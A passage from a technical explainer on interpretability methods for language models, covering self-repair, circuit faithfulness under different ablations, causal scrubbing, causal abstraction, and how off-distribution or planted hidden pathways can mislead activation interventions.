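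*The Hydra Effect* found that when researchers ablated one attention layer in a language model, another often compensated for part of the loss. It also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of whichever token is most likely. If an earlier ablation has already reduced that score, these layers may lower it less, which would offset some of the damage.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its own vector adds to the logit of the correct next token. A logit is the model's score for a token before scores are converted to probabilities. If a head adds 2 and nothing else changes, removing it should lower the logit by 2. If the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the network has repaired 1.5. The study used resample ablation and averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head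 had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across models of different sizes and families, but the repair was incomplete. It occurred even for some heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation could activate unused mechanisms. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. Self-repair, in which other components partly compensate for an ablated one, weakens this argument, although partial compensation is far from a complete spare mechanism. Dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero, encourages networks to develop backups, but *The Hydra Effect* found self-repair in models trained without it.

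Training with dropout could make zero a fair replacement for a component's value, just as blanking features during training can make a blank a fair replacement for an input feature. But Li and Janson argue that dropout would also spread each computation over more components, which would make the network harder to explain.

### Faithfulness scores for circuits

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then matches the full model. "Interpretability in the Wild" (2022), which introduced the indirect-object task, measured faithfulness by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name in the prompt. Its circuit in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the full model's difference. The paper ablated the other heads by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts that mention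 three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with small changes to the method:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads.
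- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions that belong to the circuit.
- Averaging over more prompts to obtain the mean raised the score.

The original hypothesis specified connections and positions, so the test that fits it best ablates the other connections and leaves those positions intact. In that test the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the whole model did. Scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The average of 87% therefore doesn't mean that the circuit closely imitates the model on a typical prompt.

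Testing connections instead of whole components can also move the score in the opposite direction. In a task where a model must copy a token from earlier in a sequence, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, rather than only those the discovery method had selected, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

In a second circuit, the replacement can supply a wrong answer. The model must say whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they resampled the whole model from prompts about athletes in other sports, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacements always pointed to a wrong sport. The published circuit also scored 0% with resampling, but much higher with mean ablation.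 This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than find a complete circuit.

The score for an empty circuit also affects the scale. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses mean ablation, defines faithfulness as

[m(circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(full model) − m(∅)],

where m is the measure of performance and m(∅) is its value when everything is ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3. If ablating everything with the mean leaves a difference of 0, faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. If ablating everything with prompts that have the opposite answer leaves −4, the same circuit result gives 7/8, or 87.5%.

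### What stays constant across a task

Some of the information a head carries is the same for every prompt in a task. Suppose one number in its vector is always 3 plus a part that varies between −1 and 1 and averages 0. The 3 signals that the next word should be a name, and the varying part helps to determine which name. Mean ablation replaces the number with 3, and resampling replaces it with 3 plus the varying part from another prompt. Both keep the signal that a name comes next, which zero ablation removes.

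The dataset used for the mean matters for the same reason. Averaging over indirect-object prompts keeps the signal for a name, which averaging over ordinary text would mostly lose. "Mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description unless the researcher specifies the dataset.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of replacement value can change which circuit is correct. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew its algorithm. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every sequence, so resampling this connection changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need it under that method. Zero ablation removes the position information, so under zero ablation the connection is essential.

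Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model. The methods used resampling, but their results were compared with the circuit needed under zero ablation, and all three seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on connections and compared the results with the circuit needed under resampling. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly. The earlier failure came at least partly from using different removal rules to find the circuit and to define the right answer.

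### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". In their view, a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name should use zero ablation. One who takes for granted that the model will produce a name, and wants to know how it picks which one, should use mean ablation.

One can accept this and still object that the choice of ablation isn't arbitrary, because a question stated precisely enough may have only one suitable ablation. Explaining how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, for instance, would call for zero ablation. This objection is compatible with the conclusion of Miller and colleagues, but it makes researchers responsible for choosing a question before they choose a replacement. A faithfulness score would then be incomplete without a stated question, and two different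 scores for one circuit wouldn't necessarily contradict each other.

Zero ablation suits the "from scratch" question less well than it seems to, because later layers may need a head's constant output for reasons unrelated to the task, such as keeping activations at their usual size. A circuit that still performs the task when the heads outside it are set to zero must include every such head, and the test can't distinguish these from the heads that make the model produce a name.

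Whether the mean has any use of its own is also disputed. One view is that it only approximates an ideal form of resampling, in which a researcher runs the model with many resampled values and averages the outputs. Mean ablation saves time by averaging the activations and running the model once, while resampling from a single prompt saves time by using only one draw. A defender of the mean can reply that a single draw biases the model towards the answer to that prompt, as in the sports example. Averaging the outputs over many draws would reduce this problem, but not if every replacement prompt has a wrong answer.

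*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation, but concedes that they aren't fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing uses resampling instead, partly because a model may depend on the variation that a mean removes. In early tests, even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper argues that mean ablation produces more complete circuits than replacing activations with those from another prompt. If the two prompts are closely matched, the components that process what they share look unnecessary and are left out of the circuit.

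### Finding circuits with optimised constants

Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to find circuits. Their search adjusted the constants while choosing which of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections to keep. With 1,000 connections kept for the indirect-object task, the gap was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

The tuned constants can be expected to beat the mean and resampling, because they were optimised to reduce the gap. Their advantage over counterfactual ablation is more informative, because counterfactual replacements carry some information about the prompt and the constants carry none. But tuned constants can also help the circuit do the task in a way the full model doesn't. Li and Janson limit this by giving each component a single constant, noting that a separate constant for each connection might add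 to what the model can compute.

The ablation methods can also be compared on circuits built by hand. Under optimal ablation, the hand-built circuit for indirect objects had a gap close to that of the best circuit of the same size, which was only 29% lower. Under the other ablations, even smaller automatically found circuits had gaps 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built one. Li and Janson argue that the hand-built circuit probably contains the important components because it came from careful study, so a method under which it is nearly optimal is more believable. Someone who doubts the hand-built circuit could take the same numbers as evidence against optimal ablation.

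### Comparisons across models

Mueller and colleagues compared three ablations with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. For the first three rows, they measured faithfulness at circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and reported the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. For the last row, they trained a network to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method identified the circuit's connections, so higher is better.

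| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple-choice questions | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Network with a known circuit | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual ablation looks clearly best in the first three rows, but the benchmark also used counterfactual ablation to score the circuits. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result, because circuits found with an ablation should do well when the test uses the same one. The last row's standard of correctness doesn't depend on ablation, and counterfactual ablation came last there, though by a small margin and on only one network. The benchmark also tested a weaker form of optimal ablation. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues optimised the constants separately, whereas Li and Janson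 adjust them together with the circuit.

Other conclusions hardly depend on which ablation is used. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt the task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. Circuits of neurons, the units inside MLP blocks, were much more specific to their task. The main experiments used zero ablation, and both findings held under mean ablation. The drops in accuracy under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons.

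The higher correlation is partly a result of how much of the model was removed. In the Gemma 2 models, a typical circuit for a single prompt contained more than 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, and a model that has lost most of its MLP blocks is likely to fail no matter what values replace them. The choice of replacement value mattered more for neurons. In one Llama model, removing a task's neurons lowered accuracy more than removing random neurons did, and the difference was 49% of the original accuracy under zero ablation but only 36% under mean ablation. The experiments were not repeated with resampling, so the results support only the claim that zero and mean ablation agree.

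*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to languages with little training data, found that when only a selected set of heads stayed active, accuracy varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, one comparison set of heads kept much of the accuracy when all the other heads were set to zero, yet removing that set did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that other heads could do the same work, or that setting the rest to zero had removed heads that interfered with the answer. High faithfulness under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the heads that remain.

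Two ablations may select different connections even when the underlying mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for their copying task separately for common and rare tokens, then tested each circuit on tokens of every frequency. The circuits contained different connections, but the test showed no reliable evidence that they computed anything different, though it could have missed very small advantages. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency selected different connections.

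## Causal scrubbing and resampling under a hypothesis

A standard circuit test replaces only the activations outside the circuit. Causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside it, and the researcher's hypothesis about what each component computes determines which replacements are allowed. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) gives an algorithm that makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and measures how much worse the network performs.

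A hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph of the network, in which each node is a calculation and each edge shows which result feeds into which calculation
- a simpler graph, the interpretation, whose nodes have values that a person can understand, such as "z1 is greater than 3"
- a correspondence, which matches every node of the interpretation to a node of the network

Network nodes with a match are important. According to the hypothesis, the other nodes carry no information that matters for the behaviour.

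### The algorithm, from the output backwards

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and note its correct label. Start at the output node.
2. For each important node that feeds into the current node, draw a new input on which the interpretation gives that node the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the unimportant nodes that feed into the current node, draw one random input and use their activations on it.
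4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important node, using its newly drawn input as the reference, until you reach the network's own input.
5. Calculate the output from the collected values and compare it with the label from step 1.

Causal scrubbing resamples unimportant nodes independently. For important nodes it uses a form of conditional resampling, but the draw has to match only one value in the interpretation. A vague hypothesis makes the test easy to pass. If every node of the interpretation copies the whole input, for example, the only matching replacement is the original, so the hypothesis passes automatically.

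Redwood Research illustrates the algorithm with a network that receives three numbers, z1, z2 and z3. Nodes A, B and C feed into node D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether z1 is greater than 3, B checks whether z2 is greater than 3, D is true if either check succeeds, and C and z3 don't matter.

Suppose the reference input is (5,6,7), with the label "true". The interpretation makes D true, so the algorithm may switch to another input that also makes D true, such as (8,0,4). On this input A is true, because 8 is greater than 3, and B is false. The algorithm then draws a separate input for each node:

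- for A, an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (6,2,9)
- for B, an input whose second number is not, such as (1,2,5)
- for C, any input, such as (0,9,1)

Even A receives a mixture, with 6 as its first number and the other two from another random input. If the hypothesis is right, D should still be true.

To calculate a score, suppose the network does work this way, its answers are always correct, and z1 and z2 are each greater than 3 in half of the cases, independently. Under the correct hypothesis, the scrubbed network makes no errors. Under the false hypothesis that only z1 matters, the algorithm preserves whether z1 is greater than 3 but takes B from a random input. When z1 is greater than 3, the answer is "true" regardless of B. In the other half of the cases, the right answer depends on the original z2, but the network's answer depends on the random one. The two answers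 disagree half of the time, so the scrubbed network is wrong in ½ × ½ = 25% of cases.

### How random the replacements are

An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that each node of the interpretation still receives each combination of values with its usual probability. In the example, A and B are both true in a quarter of runs, both false in a quarter, and different in the remaining half, just as without scrubbing. Of all the input-selection methods that satisfy this condition, the algorithm's has maximum entropy, meaning it is as random as the condition allows. The proof relies on the algorithm drawing the inputs behind a node independently of everything else once that node's value is fixed. However, the most random replacements are not necessarily the most damaging, so a false hypothesis can still pass.

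The hypothesis also leaves open whether unimportant nodes should take their values from the same random input. Suppose that two unimportant nodes, R and S, always equal each other, with a value of either +1 or −1, and the next node subtracts one from the other. The difference is 0 on every input, and it stays 0 if both values come from the same random input. If they come from separate inputs, the difference is 2 or −2 in half of the draws, which may disrupt the rest of the network.

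Drawing R and S separately tests the stronger of the two hypotheses, that even the relation between them doesn't matter. By default, the algorithm uses one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node, and separate inputs for those that feed into different nodes. The researchers decided against choosing a separate input for every unimportant node because the result would depend on how someone had divided the model into nodes. For example, an attention layer can be one node or one node per head.

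### Three objections to zero and mean ablation

Redwood Research wants to test whether a component's activations encode task-relevant information. Even if they don't, the network may rely on other properties of the activations, such as their usual size. Resampling keeps the activations in their usual range but breaks their connection with the current input. Redwood has three objections to replacing the activations with zero or their mean instead.

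Their first objection is that these values can be off-distribution. If a component's activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty centre. A resampled activation is always one the component produces on some input, although its combination with the other activations may be new.

They also object that a fixed value can have unpredictable effects on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose a component is irrelevant on some dataset, but setting it to its mean raises the network's numerical predictions by 3. If the right answer is 100 and the network predicts 104, mean ablation increases the error from 4 to 7, so the component looks useful. If the network predicts 96, mean ablation reduces the error from 4 to 1, so the component looks harmful.

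The third objection is that a constant removes variation the network may depend on. The appendix gives the example of a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but it was trained with dropout and learned to use M3 when M2 is knocked out, which works almost as well.

We can test this objection with a numerical example. Let M1 and M2 each write +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the correct output be their sum. M3 normally writes 0, but if M2 writes exactly 0, M3 writes 0.9 times the value that M2 would have written.

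| Replacement | Effect on the output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| M2 set to its mean, 0 | M3 takes over, and the output is off by 0.1 | 0.01 |
| M2 resampled | The output is off by 2 in half of the draws | 2 |
| M2 and M3 both set to their means, 0 | The output is off by 1 | 1 |

Mean ablation makes M2 look unimportant and would even support a circuit of M1 and M3, although M3 contributes nothing when the network runs normally. Resampling correctly shows that the network uses M2. The last row shows that mean ablation can also detect the missing information if one also removes the backup, but this requires knowing that the backup exists. The researchers admit that their example is "somewhat unrealistic", though the studies of self-repair found partial backups in real language models.

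Li and Janson's reply to the result in the second row is that resampling often gives the network the wrong value for M2, so the error of 2 includes spoofing. When M3 is disabled, losing the information causes an error of only 1. As with the main and backup heads in the previous section, the two methods test different things. Optimal ablation would show that the network could work without M2, with an error of 0.01 or less, while resampling shows that it normally uses M2.

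The harm from false information matters less if the researcher only wants to accept or reject a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the replacements are harmless, so any clear increase in the loss counts against it. The harm matters more when researchers use the size of the increase to grade a partly correct hypothesis, since a small omission can lead to a large penalty.

### Percentage of loss recovered

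Redwood Research grades hypotheses by the percentage of loss recovered:

100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original).

L_original is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after causal scrubbing, and L_random is a reference loss, which the researchers usually obtain by shuffling the correct labels among the outputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not change the average loss, and 0% means that the loss after scrubbing equals L_random. The score can be negative or exceed 100%.

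The score depends heavily on the reference. In the example with three numbers, the network outputs "true" in 75% of cases, and 75% of the labels are "true". If we shuffle the labels, they differ from the outputs in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of cases. The false hypothesis that only z1 matters led to errors in 25% of cases, so with the shuffled labels as the reference, it recovers (37.5 − 25) / 37.5 = 33% of the loss. A program that always outputs "true" is also wrong in 25% of cases, so with that program as the reference, the same hypothesis would recover 0%.

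The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that shuffled labels give a higher loss than a sensible guess without any information. They chose shuffled labels as the reference because they want to explain why the network makes the guesses it does, and shuffling represents having no explanation. They describe the percentage as an aid to comparison that is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

### Balancing brackets

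The researchers first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. They had already studied the network by other means and tested three claims:

- Claim 1: three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. The other checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
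- Claim 2: the first two heads get their information from the embedding of the first bracket and from an earlier head that calculates the proportion of opening brackets.
- Claim 3: the depth-checking head combines the results of separate checks at every position.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the loss, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific because more detail allows more replacements. The full hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

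The score of 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.2, because the network's normal loss was 0.0003 and its loss with shuffled labels was 4.30. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed network's higher loss doesn't make the hypothesis worthless, because the network remains very confident and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. But it does mean that the hypothesis didn't explain 72% of the network's ability in any ordinary sense.

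### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. An induction head helps continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier and the text now ends in "Durs", the head finds the earlier "urs" and predicts the token that followed it, "ley".

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine how much to attend to each one, and then copies information, called the value, from the positions it attends to. In the usual account of induction, a head in the first layer records the preceding token at each position. The induction head's keys use this record, while its queries and values use only the embeddings of the tokens at their own positions.

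The researchers tested this account and then refined it. The table gives the percentage of loss recovered when they scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately and together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of first-layer attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
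| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unrestricted for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replace three of these heads in the queries with simpler versions that attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The last hypothesis again uses the restricted keys of the third row. The researchers preferred it to the one that recovered 91% because it makes more specific claims about what the heads do. The table also shows the value of testing all the claims in one run, since the usual account's separate scores look much better than 35%.

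These percentages are not comparable with those from the bracket experiments because they use a different reference. L_random here is 0.213, the model's loss when only the induction heads receive another text. The normal loss was 0.160, so the usual account's 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. If shuffling the labels had given a reference loss of, say, 1, the same result would have counted as 96%.

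One author later said of such scores, in a comment on the Redwood Research post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They suggested using the percentage to search for explanations, but judging them by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. In a later comment, they said the poor scores had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter had tested an explanation of a small network that does modular arithmetic, and it held up well, so low scores are not inevitable, at least for very small networks.

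### How a false hypothesis can pass

Average loss can hide changes in error that cancel out. Suppose a model overestimates every house price by £20,000. One of its components correctly adds £10,000 for a house with a garden and subtracts £10,000 for one without, and half of the houses have gardens. If we resample this component, half of the houses get the same adjustment and keep their error of £20,000. The estimate falls by £20,000 for a quarter of the houses, reducing their error to 0, and rises by £20,000 for the other quarter, increasing their error to £40,000. The average error is still £20,000, so the false hypothesis that the component doesn't matter recovers 100% of the loss.

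Comparing the errors house by house would reveal the problem. The appendix's argument for averages is that a stricter comparison would also require explaining random noise in the model's behaviour. This is reasonable for explaining why the average loss is low, but not for finding out what each component does.

Drawing related values separately can also make a network perform better than it should. Suppose two unwanted terms are always both +1 or both −1. Their sum is then 2 or −2, and its average square is 4. If we draw the terms from separate inputs, the sum is 0 half the time and the average square falls to 2. Something similar happened with the brackets when the researchers split the depth-checking head's input into terms and drew them separately. The score rose from 77% to 84%, although they did not believe that the explanation had improved.

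As a remedy, they propose an adversary who may make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most. The adversary could insist on drawing the bracket terms together, which the hypothesis also permits, and the score would return to 77%. The adversary could also point out components that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always works, these components only do harm, so leaving them out can make an incomplete hypothesis look complete.

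Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always agree in the dataset. If x2 is always a copy of x1, the hypotheses "this node represents x1" and "this node represents x2" permit the same replacements. The problem is milder when the features usually, but not always, agree. An early hypothesis about the bracket network left out the check for an opening bracket at the start and still recovered 88% of the loss, compared with 93% after the researchers added that check.

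Hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour are also hard to distinguish. If one node of the interpretation covers a large part of the network, the test checks what that part calculates but not how. The algorithm also allows researchers to rewrite the network's graph in any way that preserves its output on every input in the dataset, even as a lookup table. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the proposal by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". In response, the appendix states that the method is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it usefully explains the mechanism. Researchers can test more of the mechanism by dividing a large node into smaller ones.

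A claim can also go untested because the dataset has no suitable replacement. The algorithm requires exact agreement, so it won't replace an activation for 2.50 with one for 2.51, even if the hypothesis is that the component represents a continuous quantity. If no other input has the same value, the algorithm can only choose the original, and the claim passes without being tested. Conditional resampling of continuous features has the same problem when a patient's measurements are unique. Redwood Research experimented with a version that allows approximate matches, but this raised further questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

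### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* describes these methods in a single formal language. It treats a network as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one. A simpler model is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result into the simpler model's variables always gives the same result as translating the change first and then making it in the simpler model.

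An ablation study needs a model with only three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether a component is ablated. When the switch is 0, the model gives the network's normal output. When it is 1, the model gives whatever the researcher predicts after ablation, such as worse performance on one task or, in a circuit test, the same behaviour as before. The prediction is right if the ablated network matches this model. The model has no variable for the information the component carries, so the study can show whether the network uses that information but not how.

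Causal scrubbing fits the same three-variable model even though its interpretation can contain many variables, because the algorithm uses them only to choose replacement inputs. It never changes the value of a variable in the interpretation to work out what effect that should have.

An interchange intervention can test a change that should alter the output. It sets a variable to its value on another input, in both the network and the interpretation. In the example with three numbers, a researcher could run the input (8,0,4) but replace A with its value on (1,6,2). A changes from true to false and B stays false, so according to the interpretation, D should become false. The researcher can then check whether the network's output changes too. Causal scrubbing would never make this replacement, because it only makes replacements that should leave the output unchanged.

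Integrated gradients also fits into this language if we apply it to a layer of activations. Let y be the layer's activations on the current input x, and let the baseline y′ be its activations on another input. Because the credits add up to the total change in output,

output with y′ in place of y = f(x) − Σᵢ IGᵢ(y, y′).

Suppose the rest of the network multiplies two activations, which are 2 and 3 on the current input and 1 and 0 on the other input. Integrated gradients gives them credits of 1.5 and 4.5, as in the earlier multiplication example. Subtracting the total credit from the normal output gives 6 − 6 = 0, which is also the output after the interchange, 1 × 0. Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients is therefore the same as choosing a replacement for an ablation. A single run with the replaced activations gives the same total with much less computation, so the integral is needed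 only to divide the change among the activations.

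## Replacement activations the model never produces by itself

Causal scrubbing inserts only activations that the network produces on some input, but it can combine activations that never occur together. Zero and mean ablation can insert vectors that the network never produces. Whether these off-distribution replacements invalidate a conclusion depends on how the later layers respond to them.

### Natural parts, unnatural whole

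Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that mixing parts of natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a model's activations for some class have two coordinates and fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second, the result is c + (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is r√2.

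Most combinations are less extreme. If the researcher picks both points uniformly at random from the disc, about 9% of the combinations land outside it.

Other shapes can have the same problem as discs. By copying coordinates one at a time from other natural points, a researcher can turn any natural point into any combination of values that the coordinates take separately. Mixing is therefore safe only if all these combinations are natural. If the natural points form a convex shape, meaning one with no dents or holes, this is true only when the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For the same reason, resampling input features independently can combine "male" with "pregnant".

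Grant and colleagues also measured the effect of three common methods on language models from the Llama family:

- Mean-difference patching adds a fixed vector, the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned features, and the rebuilt version replaces the original.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in the space of activations carry a given variable, then swaps only that part of the activation between two inputs.

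They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that a larger distance alone doesn't make the methods invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. If the next layer only uses the sum h₁ + h₂, adding 5 to h₁ and subtracting 5 from h₂ makes no difference, however unusual the new activation is. In general, a change v is harmless to a function f if f(h + v) = f(h) for every natural activation h. But harm also depends on the researcher's claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate step that the claim is about.

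Divergence is pernicious if it triggers a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if its unit activations add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. The average natural activation for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to the B activations.

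| Activation | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

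Both patches change the answer to A. In case 1, however, the patch works only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input, so the changed answer does not show that the added vector carries what the network uses to recognise A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest blend of natural A activations. In case 1 this blend is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which switches unit 3 off and returns the answer to B. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. However, case 2 has the same nearest blend, so the check also undoes the success in case 2, which used only unit 1, as a natural A input does. The blend is the average of the two natural A activations, but the network doesn't classify it as A, so it is another mean that is off-distribution.

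The damage may also appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, whose score is unit 3 plus a number from the context, minus 1. The patched activation from case 1 gives A when the context number is 0 but C when it is 0.9, although no natural activation gives C at 0.9. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

### Planting hidden pathways

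In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a natural route. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In their gender task, the model continues a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In their agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". An intervention alters the activation at one position and succeeds if the model switches to the other answer.

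Each planted unit measures the network's activity in some direction u at a later layer and computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to that layer and b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any of the task's prompts. The unit therefore outputs 0 on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit wakes up and can influence the answer.

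Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time and varied how they acted on the model. Some wrote directly to the output, some drove one existing neuron, and some drove 64. In the hardest version, called "in-range" pathways, the units drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Switching the pathways off shows which successful interventions depended on them. If the model then returns to its old answer, the intervention had produced the right answer through the wrong pathways. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

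### Distance is a poor guide

They then tested whether wrong-route successes had activations unusually far from natural ones. They scored each measure by how often it gave a higher value to a random wrong-route success than to a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations scored only 0.21 to 0.46. This means the wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

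Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Treating closeness as the warning sign wouldn't solve the problem, because both measures were near chance (0.47 to 0.62) on the agreement task in the two Pythia models.

The distance to the fitted surface was better at detecting when a planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. When Liu and Chen tested this with failed interventions included, distance scored 0.65 to 0.84 for the three easier kinds of pathway. It can therefore identify interventions that strongly affect the model, but a researcher interpreting a successful experiment needs to know whether the success is genuine.

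The benchmark's design contributes to this result, because the planted units activate just above the natural maximum and have strong effects, so small changes easily trigger them. Hidden pathways that arise naturally may be harder to trigger. The experiment shows that a replacement close to natural activations can still take an unnatural route, but not that close replacements are generally riskier than distant ones.

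### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative examines how the intervention affects later neurons. They record each later neuron's range on natural prompts that lead to each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. If an intervention makes the model output "she", they repeat the intervention while forcing every later neuron in the MLP blocks at the final position into its range for natural "she" prompts. The score is how much this reduces the lead of "she" over "he", divided by the typical lead on natural prompts.

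Suppose the typical lead is 4 and the intervention gives "she" a lead of 5. If "he" leads by 1 after clamping, the score is (5 + 1)/4 = 1.5, so the decision depended on unnatural activity. If "she" still leads by 4.8, the score is 0.05. Harmless divergence scores 0 because it doesn't affect the later neurons.

The table gives the range of results over the four models and both tasks, counting only successful interventions. The Mahalanobis distance in the second row measures distance relative to how much natural activations vary in each direction. The intervention in the last row first moves each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted through similar natural activations, then clamps the neurons.

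| Measure | Easier pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Surface fitting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

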